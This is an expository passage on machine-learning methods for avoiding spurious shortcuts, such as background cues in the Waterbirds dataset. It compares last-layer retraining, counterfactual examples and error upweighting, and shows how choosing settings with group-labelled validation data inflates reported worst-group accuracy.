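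Last-layer retraining has fewer weights to fit, but finding balanced examples can take a lot of labelling. Someone would need to label about 1,370 random training images to find 16 waterbirds on land. A developer who suspects that the model relies on the background could search for such images or make them, and active learning can find some even when no one suspects a particular shortcut. The features may also be worse after so little training, since the linear classifiers that Tamkin and colleagues fitted to such features were wrong more than half the time.

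With only a few dozen labels, methods that add information about the task directly are therefore more practical. A developer who knows the cue can write counterfactual examples or an inoculation prompt. If the cue is unknown, the developer can still use the penalty on weight changes, which recovered part of the lost accuracy in few-shot NLI.

Published comparisons can understate how much the other methods depend on group labels, because researchers usually choose settings such as training length by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. Liu and colleagues repeated their experiments, choosing settings by average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels. Error upweighting's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both results are lower than those of ordinary training with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy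 (72.6% and 47.2%).

A smaller validation set can be enough, up to a point. On Waterbirds, error upweighting still reached 86.9% when Liu and colleagues chose its settings with about 120 validation images, but only 76.0% with about 60. If 23% of those 60 images are waterbirds, as in the training set, and half of the waterbirds are on land, the two waterbird groups are the smallest, with about seven images each. One mistake then changes a group's measured accuracy by about 14 points.

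Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone with group-labelled data should train on it as well as use it to choose settings. This is especially relevant when labels are scarce. A developer with 64 training labels and 120 group-labelled validation images has paid for 184 labels. About 60 of the validation images show a mismatched bird, compared with about three of the training images.
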